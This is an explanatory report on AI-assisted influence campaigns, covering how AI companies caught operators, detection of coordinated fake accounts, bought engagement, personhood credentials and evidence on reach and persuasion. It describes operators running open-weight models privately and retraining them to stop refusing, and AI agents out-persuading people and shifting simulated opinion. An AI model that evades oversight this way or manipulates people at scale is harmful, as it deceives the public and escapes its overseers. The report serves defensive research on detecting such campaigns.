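The operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, a shortcut that "helped get them caught", Darren Linvill of Clemson University said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). One report described how they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event, and a Polish member of the European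 Parliament reacted to news of it. But the operatives also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports are better evidence of what they attempted than of what they achieved.

Tracing AI-generated content can also lead investigators to people who barely use AI. OpenAI's investigation of the Burke Institute began with social media posts written by ChatGPT and led to a website full of articles that ChatGPT had not written. According to Brandt in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI.

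### Models that run in private

All these discoveries depended on operators using a company's hosted model. An operator can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters, and running it on private computers. No AI company can then see the plans, persona files or requests for 50 tweets, or ban the operator. The operator can also retrain the model to stop it refusing requests.

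In September 2025 Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, reported that a Russian network called CopyCop was using its own modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 models. Running the models privately hid the writing process, but the operators still had to put their websites on the public internet, and Insikt Group identified at least 200 new ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI can expect to catch operators who value convenience or better models more than secrecy. As open-weight models improve, fewer operators will have to give up secrecy to get either. Platforms would still see the accounts, and hosting companies would still see who rented their servers.

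### The price of a fake account

A language model can write a profile for almost nothing, but most platforms require each new account to confirm a code sent by text message. Sellers with large banks of SIM cards will receive the code for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced an index of the daily price of these verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. Min (2025) reports that some verifications cost as little as eight cents.

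The next table uses average prices for the year to July 2025 to estimate what the bridge campaign's 2,200 accounts would cost to verify.

| Country of the phone number | Average price | Cost for 2,200 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $10,846 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $7,128 |
| United States | $0.26 | $572 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $220 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $176 |

Phone verifications are expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo identification. Similar rules elsewhere would probably raise prices, but an operator could still buy foreign numbers unless the platform treated a mismatch between the number's country and the account's claimed location as suspicious. Even at the Japanese price, the verifications would be a minor expense for a consortium hoping to build a toll bridge.

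Raising the price of verification would be much more effective if the platform found accounts quickly. Suppose the platform removes all 2,200 accounts every week and the agency replaces them each time for the 17 weeks before the council votes. The agency would need 37,400 verifications, which would cost about $9,700 with American phone numbers and $184,000 with Japanese ones. It would also lose each account's followers and history, which may be worth more than the verification.

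The index could also provide an early warning. Prices for Telegram and WhatsApp accounts appear to rise in countries about to hold national elections, which suggests that influence operations are buying the accounts. But it's impossible to tell from prices who the buyers are, and scammers may also be more active before an election.

### Proving that an account has a person behind it

A personhood credential would tie an account to a human being instead of a phone number. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues set out the idea in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and the person can use it on many services without revealing their name or letting the services link their accounts. One way to build it works like this:

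1. A resident shows an issuer, such as a government office, that she is a real person who doesn't already have its credential. Her phone generates a secret number, *k*, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it.
2. When she joins a platform, her phone combines the secret with the platform's name to produce a code:

$$N = H(k, \text{platform})$$

3. Her phone sends the code with a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates mathematically that the code comes from a certified secret without revealing which one.
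4. The platform checks whether it has seen the code before.

Here *H* is a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same output but is practically impossible to reverse. If the resident tries to open a second account on the same platform, her phone will produce the same code, and the platform can refuse it. Another platform would receive a different code, so the two companies couldn't use the codes to match her accounts.

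The bridge agency would then need the credentials of 2,200 people. It could still pay residents to lend theirs, and a language agent could write everything those accounts posted. If people could get credentials from several issuers, each person could supply several accounts. The system mainly makes it harder for a few people to pose as thousands, and it would not have exposed the Social Research Center's employees, who were real people.

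The first privacy objection is that the issuer has to check who people are, so it may hold a list of everyone with a credential, even if it can't see where they use it. A government could demand that list, or refuse credentials to its critics. If the issuer and a platform kept detailed records, they might also identify someone by comparing certification times with account creation times. People without identity documents could lose access, and anyone who keeps a second account for a sensitive subject might have to give it up.

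Verifying people by their bodies instead of their documents creates other risks, because nobody can change an iris the way they can change a stolen password. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans irises to establish that each user is a unique person. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there, after finding that the collection broke the country's data protection law. A platform could reduce these risks by accepting credentials from several issuers and making them optional, but operators could then use accounts without credentials.

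### Who can still look

Outside researchers have lost much of the data that coordination detectors need. Twitter ended free access to its programming interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, in August 2024. The Indiana group had developed its methods on Twitter data, and Giglietto and colleagues had used CrowdTangle to find Italian networks. Meta's replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to approved academic and non-profit researchers, but most newsrooms that used CrowdTangle don't qualify.

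The European Union, by contrast, has expanded researchers' legal right to platform data. Since October 2025, approved researchers studying risks to the EU can ask the largest platforms for internal data, which could include the login and device records that outsiders normally never see. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Researchers therefore have a stronger legal right to data in the EU than in the United States, but they still depend on companies to comply.

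The US government closed several units that did this work. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and in April the State Department shut its office for countering foreign information manipulation. That August, the director of national intelligence announced plans to move the Foreign Malign Influence Center's core functions into other offices. Britain has set up a unit to combat disinformation from Russia and AI, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

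In late 2026, much of the public evidence about AI-run campaigns comes from AI companies and platforms. Brandt, who used to direct the Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that AI companies should publish threat reports as routinely as social media companies have learned to do. Regular reports would give journalists and academics more leads, but the companies would still choose which cases to disclose. The companies also need leads from outside. Anthropic's Central African investigation began with people who were already following a radio station and its Russian backers, and who didn't need to see any prompts.

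## Telling manipulation from activism and paid promotion

Protesters, unions, fan groups and election campaigns all coordinate. Suppose a commuters' union opposes the toll bridge and asks its 400 members to post the same link and hashtag at 8 a.m. on the day of the council's hearing. A coordination detector may rate these members as more suspicious than the agency's 200 accounts, because the agency uses a language model to vary its accounts' posts.

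Real people sometimes act together to disrupt other people's conversations online. In June 2020 Coda Story reported that fans of Korean pop music had flooded far-right hashtags such as #whitelivesmatter with music videos to keep far-right campaigns from gaining traction there. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes the researcher Shannon McGregor, who wrote that election campaigns also routinely recruit supporters to post together.

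### The burden on "inauthentic"

Unions and troll farms both coordinate, so Facebook's phrase "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" relies on the word "inauthentic" to distinguish them. The legal scholar evelyn douek objected in 2020 that neither "coordinated" nor "inauthentic" describes a plain fact. Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020) quotes her view that defining them is "far from a value-free judgment call". She argued that nearly everything online involves some attempt to game the algorithms, that both qualities are matters of degree, and that all sorts of people would exploit the ambiguity.

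François and douek (2021), in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, found signs of this ambiguity in the platforms' disclosures. Facebook reported American campaigns linked to Turning Point USA and to Roger Stone, an associate of Donald Trump. Both had spread to other platforms, but neither Google nor Twitter disclosed them. Twitter left them out because its archive covered only operations it could attribute to a state. Google and Twitter did list a large Chinese campaign known as Spamouflage, which Facebook did not include in its reports on coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

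François and douek conclude that platforms judge subjectively what counts as manipulation, and that these judgements may depend partly on what a company wants to announce. A company can also remove a network as spam, in which case outsiders usually see the removal only as part of a total in a table. On election day in 2020, YouTube used its spam rule against popular videos that broadcast fake results, when it had no rule against false claims of victory. In their 2026 chapter on coordination, Giglietto and colleagues warn that this lack of transparency comes with a risk of silencing activists.

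Facebook can reply that its rule requires fake accounts to be central to the operation. Whether the commuting nurse exists is a factual question, which leaves Facebook much less discretion than whether she is "authentic". But Facebook still decides how many fake accounts make them central. A narrow rule also covers less, and Rogers and Righetti (2025) conclude in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?* that Meta has narrowed its definition so far that some activity it once counted can now stay up.

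Some researchers would drop the word "inauthentic" altogether. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, an overview of recent research, summarises Thiele's argument that the word confuses deception with the real problem, the intent to manipulate. The word also fits badly on platforms where most people use pseudonyms. Thiele proposes describing campaigns by how large, elaborate and disguised they are. These traits are easier to observe than intent, but a platform would still have to decide how much disguise to allow.

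### Legislators, protesters and tactical voters

Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested a detector on groups with honest reasons to coordinate. They used ten operations that Twitter had exposed and four ordinary groups: 527 accounts of members of the US Congress, 568 of British members of parliament, 818 of academics and security professionals, and 543 chosen at random.

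For each group, they built six networks. Five linked accounts that did the same thing within a minute of each other, such as tweeting the same text, hashtag or web address. The sixth linked accounts that retweeted each other, with no time limit. They summarised each network with seven numbers, such as how many accounts it contained and how many links each account had. They then used a random forest to predict from these 42 numbers whether a group's activity came from an operation.

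| Groups in the test | Share that were operations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | About a quarter | 0.985 | 0.982 |
| Seen in training | About a tenth | 0.980 | 0.971 |
| New to the detector | About a quarter | 0.602 | 0.877 |
| New to the detector | About a tenth | 0.283 | 0.715 |

These results are based on one week of activity at a time. In tests on new groups, four in ten flags were wrong when operations made up about a quarter of the test, and seven in ten were wrong when they made up about a tenth. On a real platform, honest groups would outnumber operations by far more than they did in these tests.

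The researchers examined the ten days on which the detector most often mistook an ordinary group for an operation. Three coincided with political events, when members of Congress were responding to the 2019 State of the Union address and to the president's declaration of a national emergency, and British members of parliament were marking Remembrance Sunday. The other seven were quiet days with no obvious explanation, so ignoring activity around major events would not have solved the problem.

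The detector had learned, sensibly, to treat large retweet networks as a sign of an ordinary community and many accounts sharing the same link within a minute as a sign of an operation. It would therefore be less likely to flag legislators who retweet their colleagues over the course of a week, but more likely to flag the union's members when they share a link together at eight o'clock.

*Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020), a study of tweets about the election, found some coordination in every online community it examined. The most coordinated groups were small sets of activists and political antagonists, not supporters of the main parties.

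*The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (Hristakieva, Cresci and colleagues, 2021) tried to separate harmless groups from harmful ones. The researchers compared the retweets of the 10,782 accounts that had retweeted most and found seven groups. One of the most tightly coordinated consisted of 101 accounts protesting against the "loan charge", a retrospective tax. The researchers then scored each account's own tweets with a classifier that recognises propaganda from features such as vocabulary, emotion and writing style.

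The loan-charge protesters had the lowest propaganda scores, so the researchers judged them coordinated but harmless. They reached the same verdict on 296 accounts campaigning about women's pensions. But they associated a group of 2,258 accounts with harmful behaviour because its more coordinated members tended to use more propaganda (a correlation of 0.81). The group promoted tactical voting, which here meant backing whichever candidate was most likely to beat the Conservatives. Its posts encouraged people to register to vote and shared an article in which Boris Johnson's former boss called him unfit to be prime minister.

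That is ordinary election campaigning, even if some of it was rude. The researchers had no independent list of harmful groups to check their judgements against. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) adds that the data can't establish whether the accounts were authentic. A propaganda score mostly measures tone, so it would penalise angry residents and pass a polite fake account posing as a nurse. It would also make more mistakes about some groups than others, as happened when detectors wrongly flagged some political communities on Telegram far more often than others.

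### Other signs of an operation

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) described telling authentic from inauthentic coordination as "still largely unsolved". Researchers and investigators have suggested several further signs, and each works better on some cases than on others.

Central direction is an imperfect sign of manipulation, though an operation normally has somebody in charge. In the British data, Hristakieva and colleagues thought that a few influential people drove the large party groups, while the small activist groups behaved more like grassroots movements. But a party leader whose supporters repost his messages is campaigning, and the union's organisers direct their members too. Some manipulation also has no visible centre. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* describes a study of Serbia's ruling party, whose supporters form a decentralised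 network and imitate one another, so a defender searching for a central bot farm would miss them.

It makes more sense to ask whether an account's owner is pretending to be somebody else than whether the account shows a real name, because people who fear the police or an employer also hide their names. A protester in China who uses a pseudonym is still a protester, but the bridge campaign's nurse doesn't exist. The stock photographs on the fake accounts run by Rally Forge, Turning Point's marketing firm, were evidence of such a pretence. Without such clues, a platform may need login records or an identity check to tell whether the owner is pretending.

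Investigators found clues to the Azerbaijani network and the Internet Research Agency in accounts that posted during working hours, but a union's communications staff also post during working hours. Vargas and colleagues note that staff may run legislators' accounts and schedule their posts. The timing is more revealing when it contradicts who an account claims to be, for instance when a supposed student in Ohio is active only during the Moscow working day. Language agents can post at any hour, so an operator who uses them can easily avoid this pattern.

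*Attentional DoS* (2026) mentions a more specific clue: accounts that post at the same moment and then immediately delete their posts. Supporters who want people to read their message have little reason to do this, although some might delete posts for safety. The clue may reliably identify operators who do this, but it can't identify the rest.

Payment is the hardest sign to interpret. In September 2020 Twitter and Facebook removed accounts linked to Turning Point Action, an affiliate of Turning Point USA, after *The Washington Post* found that the group was paying teenagers to post and that at least some of them used their own accounts without mentioning the arrangement. *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?* (McGregor, 2020) reports that most of the messages were comments on news posts that cast doubt on the electoral process and played down the threat of Covid-19.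 The teenagers were real and may have believed what they wrote. Political parties and unions also pay people to post, but readers normally know whom those people work for.

### Real people with a hidden sponsor

Checking accounts won't reveal a hidden sponsor when real people take secret payments and post under their own names. The best-known recent example is Tenet Media, a Tennessee company that published videos by established right-wing American commentators.

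On 4 September 2024 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. It alleged that they had secretly sent nearly $10 million through foreign shell companies to an American company. The indictment didn't name the company, but the description matched Tenet. Since November 2023 the company had published about 2,000 videos, which had more than 16 million views on YouTube alone. One commentator's contract offered $400,000 a month for four videos a week, plus a $100,000 signing bonus.

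According to the indictment, the commentators believed the money came from a wealthy European investor, "Eduard Grigoriann", who did not exist. Several said afterwards that they were victims of the scheme, and prosecutors did not charge them. The indictment also describes one RT employee asking the company to blame Ukraine and the United States for a terrorist attack on a Moscow concert hall. These are allegations, and the two employees were at large when prosecutors announced the charges.

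None of the detectors in this debate checks for a hidden sponsor, which was the fact that mattered here. The commentators were who they said they were and appeared openly on the same channel, and the sponsor would have been just as hidden if a video had been accurate. The evidence in the indictment came from bank transfers, contracts and private messages.

American law requires disclosure in some of these cases. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or other client abroad generally have to register with the Justice Department and label the material they distribute. The Federal Trade Commission requires anyone who takes money to endorse a product to say so clearly, but this rule doesn't cover political opinion. Campaigns have to report what they spend, and many of their online advertisements need a disclaimer.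 But when the Federal Election Commission updated its internet advertising rules in 2023, it did not require influencers to label posts that a campaign had paid for.

The European Union has gone further since October 2025 by requiring paid political advertising to carry a label that identifies the sponsor. The rule can also cover an influencer's paid post.

All these rules depend on people declaring their own payments. Software can check whether a post carries a label, but it can't tell that an unlabeled post needs one unless it knows about the payment. If several influencers suddenly start making the same argument, a journalist may have reason to ask questions, but the influencers may just have read the same article. Proof usually comes from an insider, a leaked contract or an investigator with the power to demand bank records. In the United States, investigations like the Tenet case have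 become less likely because in February 2025 the attorney general restricted criminal charges under the foreign agents law to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

Contracts revealed a domestic case in August 2025, when Taylor Lorenz reported in *WIRED* that Chorus, a programme for Democratic-leaning influencers, was offering participants up to $8,000 a month. The money came from the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors, and the contracts restricted what participants could reveal about the arrangement. Some participants replied that nobody told them what to say. That may be true, but their audiences still couldn't take the payments into account.

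Anthropic documented that the Emirati-linked operator of the "Deadshot" persona ghost-wrote testimony for two real, named people to deliver at the United Nations Human Rights Council in 2026, under instructions that kept any mention of the United Arab Emirates out of both speeches. The operator also paid for the campaign's network of social media accounts. An internal report called the network's apparent independence its "greatest strategic asset". Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience, and it does not report any payment to the two speakers.

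### Buying popularity

Buying fake engagement is much easier than hiring a well-known commentator. A customer chooses a post and a number of likes on a website and pays, usually in cryptocurrency. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has been testing this market since 2019 by buying fake engagement for its own posts and observing how the platforms respond.

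*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round of tests, which ran from September to November 2025. The team created 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and ordered engagement from ten sellers. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, which they traced to 30,011 fake accounts. At the prices they found, €10 would buy 156,000 views on X.

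| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Bought engagement still there after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the study gives both) |

The average platform removed 50.4% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. But removing an account doesn't necessarily remove its engagement. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all the accounts but left most of their engagement in place, and on Bluesky none of the engagement disappeared.

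The speed of removal is harder to judge because the published figures show what remained after several weeks, not when each removal happened. Sellers delivered about 76.5% of an order within three days, down from 96% the year before, and the researchers take this drop as a sign of better defences. But if the bridge agency bought likes three days before the council's vote, most would still arrive in time, and it wouldn't matter much if they disappeared a month later.

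No platform removed more than a quarter of the sample of fake accounts that the researchers reported, and X removed 2.5%. TikTok cleared the fake activity from the posts that the researchers showed it, but not from the others. It could evidently recognise or confirm the activity once somebody pointed it out, but its routine checks had missed it.

The team also bought advertising accounts and used them to promote posts. They got 206,234 views for €130 and 17,442 fake comments on the same advertisements for another €121. On Instagram they received more than three times as many comments as they had ordered, while on TikTok they received none. When an operator advertises this way, the platform's own system distributes the message, so the views may come from real people even though the advertiser is fake.

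Most buyers of online engagement aren't running influence operations. In 2019 NATO StratCom COE estimated that more than 90% of bought engagement served commercial purposes, although it also found such engagement on 721 political pages and 52 official government pages. In 2025 the fake accounts still mainly promoted cryptocurrency scams and other non-political material, but some also praised China's armed forces.

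Fake likes on a politician's page don't prove that the politician bought them. A supporter might have bought them, or an opponent hoping to cause a scandal. Tracing the payments is also difficult. Latvia's financial intelligence unit examined ten of the researchers' cryptocurrency payments and could reliably trace only four to the seller. The other six went through payment services that mix many customers' money. The unit already knew that the researchers were the buyers, whereas an ordinary investigation would have to identify the buyer.

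### A million views for a prime minister

The Turkish company that sold a manipulation platform for Malaysian politics combined bought popularity with most of the other methods. Anthropic links the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri in Istanbul, which presented it as a tool against disinformation. The company loaded census data and millions of voter records into it so customers could target each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty.

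The platform's 1,000 or so fake X accounts supplied the engagement. A dashboard displayed the likes and views for each target, and the user could set the total number of artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request to support the sitting prime minister with one million views on the prime minister's own account. At the price the NATO researchers found on the open market, that many views on X would cost about €64.

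The dashboard credited another account, belonging to a senior government official, with figures in the millions. Anthropic could not verify these figures because they came from the operator's own software, and a company selling popularity has a reason to exaggerate. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread into real communities. The operator also tried to win a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

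Anyone looking at the prime minister's page would have seen only a view count. X doesn't publish who viewed a post, so outsiders can't check whether a million views came from a million people or from 1,000 accounts viewing it 1,000 times each. X could check its own records, but it couldn't tell from them whether the prime minister's office, a party official or an eager supporter had made the request, and Anthropic doesn't say who did.

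### What data can establish

Artificial amplification is the label a platform can most often justify from its own data. If 2,000 accounts share a few devices and like whatever posts a customer pays to promote, X can conclude that the likes are fake without knowing who bought them.

Data can show that accounts behave more alike than chance would explain, and login records may show that one operator runs them all. If the accounts belong to different people, investigators still have to find out whether those people agreed to act together and whether they misled anyone. Payment leaves almost no trace in the data that platforms normally examine, unless the sponsor pays through the platform.

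| Label | What a platform's data can show | What needs an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | That fake accounts supplied the likes or views | Who ordered them |
| Coordinated | Unlikely similarities, and sometimes a single operator | Whether separate people made a plan, and whether they deceived anyone |
| Paid | Little or nothing | Who paid, for what, and whether the recipient knew the source |

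This makes some responses safer than others. When the agency uses its rented accounts to like a real resident's complaint about the traffic, X can subtract those likes without deciding whether the resident did anything wrong. But if X suspends the union's members for posting together at eight o'clock, it accuses 400 people of deception when the evidence shows only that they were organised.

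## How far coordinated accounts reach and what removing them changes

Removing a correctly identified operation may prevent very little harm, either because hardly anyone read its posts or because much of its audience had already seen them. A defender needs a record of who saw the posts to tell which, and normally only the platform has one.

### Who saw the networks in 2020

Meta supplied such a record to Appel and colleagues for the 2020 US election. Of the 49 networks in their study, Meta had removed 13 for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The other 36 appeared to be seeking money and used politics to attract clicks. Between June 2020 and February 2021, at least 37 million adult Facebook users in the United States, about 15% of those active, saw content from these networks. On Instagram the figure was 3 million, or 2%.

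Most of these people saw very little. A post counted as viewed on Facebook after a quarter of a second on screen, so the 37 million include people who scrolled past. People who saw any of the posts saw fewer than five on average in nearly eight months, and 1% of active users accounted for 55% of the views. Among survey participants who encountered a network in the 41 days before the election, network posts made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they viewed, and 3% at the 99th percentile.

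The totals are still a lower bound. They cover only networks that Meta detected, and Meta had lost most of the data on three. They also leave out comments, which were the main activity of Rally Forge, the marketing firm that worked for Turning Point USA. Meta paid for the research and decided which accounts belonged to each network, and the academics could not check whether its data were complete. The data predate language agents, so they don't measure how far a swarm of them would reach.

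### A few accounts with a large audience

Three networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached on the two platforms, and nearly 80% of those on Facebook. The table shows each network's audience alongside its account count from Appel and colleagues' supplement. Some people saw a network's posts both directly and through a reshare, so the last two columns overlap.

| Network | Accounts, Pages and groups | People reached | Directly | Through reshares by unaffiliated accounts |
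|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rally Forge | 338 | 13.4 million | 1.3 million | 13.0 million |
| Kosovo group with a hijacked comedy Page | 7 | 10.5 million | 3.6 million | 7.7 million |
| Kosovo group posing as an American | 13 | 9.7 million | 0.5 million | 9.4 million |

Together these networks had 358 of the 4,714 accounts in the study, less than 8%. A detector that found every account except theirs would have had a recall of 92% but missed most of the audience. A Pakistani network with 676 accounts reached only 2.4 million people, and eight networks reached fewer than 1,000 Facebook users each. The five Russian networks that Meta removed for coordinated inauthentic behaviour each reached at most about 30,000 Facebook users.

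The two Kosovo groups would have been difficult for either kind of detector to catch. Seven accounts give a coordination detector very little to compare, and a truth classifier would have flagged little in articles copied from Fox News. Some readers noticed a better clue and commented under the posts that the comedy Page had been hacked. Both groups were also probably motivated by money, so a defender looking only for political operations could have ignored them. The financially motivated networks reached 27.7 million Facebook users in total, compared with 15.3 million for the other 13 networks.

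Coordinated posts on Twitter also spread unevenly. Di Marco and colleagues reconstructed how 49,331 tweets about the 2019 British election passed from one user to another, and found that coordinated accounts had little influence on their spread. They then simulated the spread of posts through retweet networks from state-backed operations, giving each account one chance to pass a post to each neighbour. In several operations, the operators' accounts spread posts at least as widely as the same number of well-connected accounts. But the simulation only estimated how far posts could travel, and in the Spanish network half the accounts belonged to the operation, so some of the spread there was among its own accounts.

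### What early removal can prevent

Only 5.67% of the Facebook users who saw a network's posts reshared any, but their reshares reached most of its audience. For every person who saw a Rally Forge post directly, ten saw one because an account outside the network had reshared it. Removing an account before its posts spread therefore prevents many more views than its own followers would have added.

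The benefit of removing accounts depends heavily on timing. Suppose the bridge campaign would collect 100,000 views over the 17 weeks before the council votes. If the views arrive evenly, removing the accounts after week 4 prevents 76% of them, while waiting until week 15 prevents 12%. But if residents widely share one post in week 3, bringing in 70,000 of the views, and the rest arrive evenly, removal after week 4 prevents only 23%. The second case may be more realistic, since a few networks and a small group of resharers produced so much of the reach in 2020. A platform with limited staff should therefore probably start with suspicious accounts whose posts are spreading fastest.

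Removing an account achieves less once real people have passed its posts on. Deleting a Facebook post normally removes its content from reshares too, but screenshots and copies remain, and people may remember what they read. Residents who now make the nurse's argument in their own words will go on making it, and they have done nothing wrong. Much of the material also exists elsewhere. The Kosovo group's articles were copied, for example, and people could still read the originals.

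Appel and colleagues conclude that targeting the networks may not be enough unless platforms also address why people reshare the posts. They couldn't say what those reasons were, or whether the networks deliberately sought out people with many followers. One partial clue is that the audience was older and more conservative than Facebook's users in general, spent more time on the site, and saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Even with the networks removed, many of these people would have kept seeing similar claims from politicians and neighbours who spread falsehoods openly.

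### Whether the posts changed minds

The same study compared people who had seen the networks' posts with people who hadn't. Only two networks, the hijacked comedy Page and one from North Macedonia, had reached enough of the 72,962 survey participants to analyse. Those who had seen their posts were worse at telling true statements from false ones and clicked on more partisan news. But these differences may have existed before they saw the posts.

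To allow for this, the researchers reweighted the unexposed participants so that the two groups matched on average in age, politics, media habits and other traits recorded beforehand. Most of the differences then largely disappeared. Their checks showed that an unmeasured trait could easily have changed the results, so they warn against reading them as evidence that the networks had an effect or that they had none.

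*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady et al., 2023), the best-known study of that campaign, reached a similar result. It found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the agency's accounts in 2016 and changes in people's attitudes or voting. The study is also the source of the figure that 1% of users saw 70% of the content. Its findings are good evidence against a large direct effect on Twitter users, but weaker evidence against a small one. The researchers also had to infer what people had seen because they didn't have Twitter's record of views.

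Defenders of takedowns reply that influence operations have aims other than persuasion. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) presents an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who measured whether a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 could change what people talk about. The campaign invented stories that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxuries such as a Bugatti and a villa in Egypt, and it used social media influencers to spread them.

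The invented purchases made the stories easy to trace. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before a story claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on the firm's jewellery. The researchers could therefore count posts on X that mentioned both and divide by all posts that mentioned Zelenskyy:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{posts with "Zelenskyy" and "Cartier"}}{\text{posts with "Zelenskyy"}}$$

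Across 11 stories, the average share in the first week was about 8%. Linvill argues that this can matter even if no reader changes their mind, because policymakers may take the conversation as a sign of what the public believes.

This is a large effect on attention, though it may not be typical. The researchers chose well-documented stories, and stories that nobody noticed would have left less documentation. Posts mocking or fact-checking the Cartier story also count the same as posts by people who believed it. The result gives some support to the case for judging truth, since a fact-checker could refute these invented stories, but a refutation may also help an operator who only wants attention.

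### Whether AI increases the effect

AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce without obviously making it less convincing. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly.org, a Russian-linked website, before and after its operators adopted AI tools. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the researchers examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output had doubled. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the earlier ones.

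This evidence is better than a laboratory test of what a model could write, because real operators published the articles. But the experiment showed the articles to readers, whereas operators have to attract their own, which they find hard. Doubling the number of equally persuasive articles doubles their effect only if the number of readers also doubles.

Language models perform better in conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other people in 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts had researched their subjects and could win £1,000 bonuses. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising donations for Save the Children. Its advantage seemed to come from supplying more information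 faster. Coached experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

A fake nurse account that leaves one-line comments under news stories can't use AI's persuasive advantage, but a language agent that argues with residents one at a time could, if they were willing to argue. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) suggests that turning persuasive ability into real-world influence may be harder than the experiments imply. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and says there is no evidence of this happening outside studies. That lack of evidence is informative about large public campaigns, but less so about private conversations, which leave few public traces.

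Simulations produce much larger effects. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* describes 80 AI agents arguing with 200 simulated people over 50 rounds. The effect ranged from 33.2 percentage points for capitalism to 0.5 for feminism. In further tests on abortion, 5 or 20 agents made no detectable difference, and the effect first appeared with 40.

The experiment also tested removing the 80 agents early. When they left after 10 rounds, opposition to abortion ended up one point higher than it would have been without them. When they left after 30 rounds, it stayed 5.5 points higher, apparently because the simulated people kept reinforcing one another's new opinions. If real people behaved this way, a late takedown would leave much of the accounts' effect in place.

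The simulation is weak evidence about real people, because its 200 users were language models playing Reddit users. The 80 agents also made up 29% of the participants, whereas the networks on Facebook supplied only 0.3% of the political content that exposed users viewed. The results also depend on the set-up. In another test, a single agent whose posts all 50 simulated people could see raised opposition from 10.4% to 42.9%, although 20 agents had no measurable effect among 200. The simulation is more useful for suggesting what to measure, such as visibility and time before removal, than for predicting how many people would change their minds.

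In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether these campaigns influence public opinion. That seems fair, since the gains in production are well documented but the influence on opinion has not been well documented outside experiments.

### What takedowns and demotion have achieved

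There is little published evidence on how much reach a takedown prevents. Platforms usually report how many accounts they removed, which doesn't measure how many people would otherwise have seen the posts.

Appel and colleagues came closest to an experiment on reach. As part of the wider election project, some consenting Facebook users received a feed without reshares for three months, and others received a chronological feed. Both groups saw less from the deceptive networks and engaged with them less. But they also used Facebook less overall, and too few of them had encountered a network for the researchers to tell whether its posts lost more of their audience than other posts did. The changes also applied to everybody's posts, so the experiment didn't test the effect of demoting only the accounts that a detector had flagged. Another paper from the project reported in its title that reshares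 "do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions".

The Internet Research Agency's posts may have reached as many as 126 million Facebook users in the two years around the 2016 election. In 2020 Meta removed two networks that it linked to the agency. The networks had reached only about 15,500 and 1,800 people in the United States. Better detection may explain much of the fall, but the comparison is rough. The first figure is an estimate of potential exposure, while the others count actual views, and the agency may have changed its methods or targets in the meantime.

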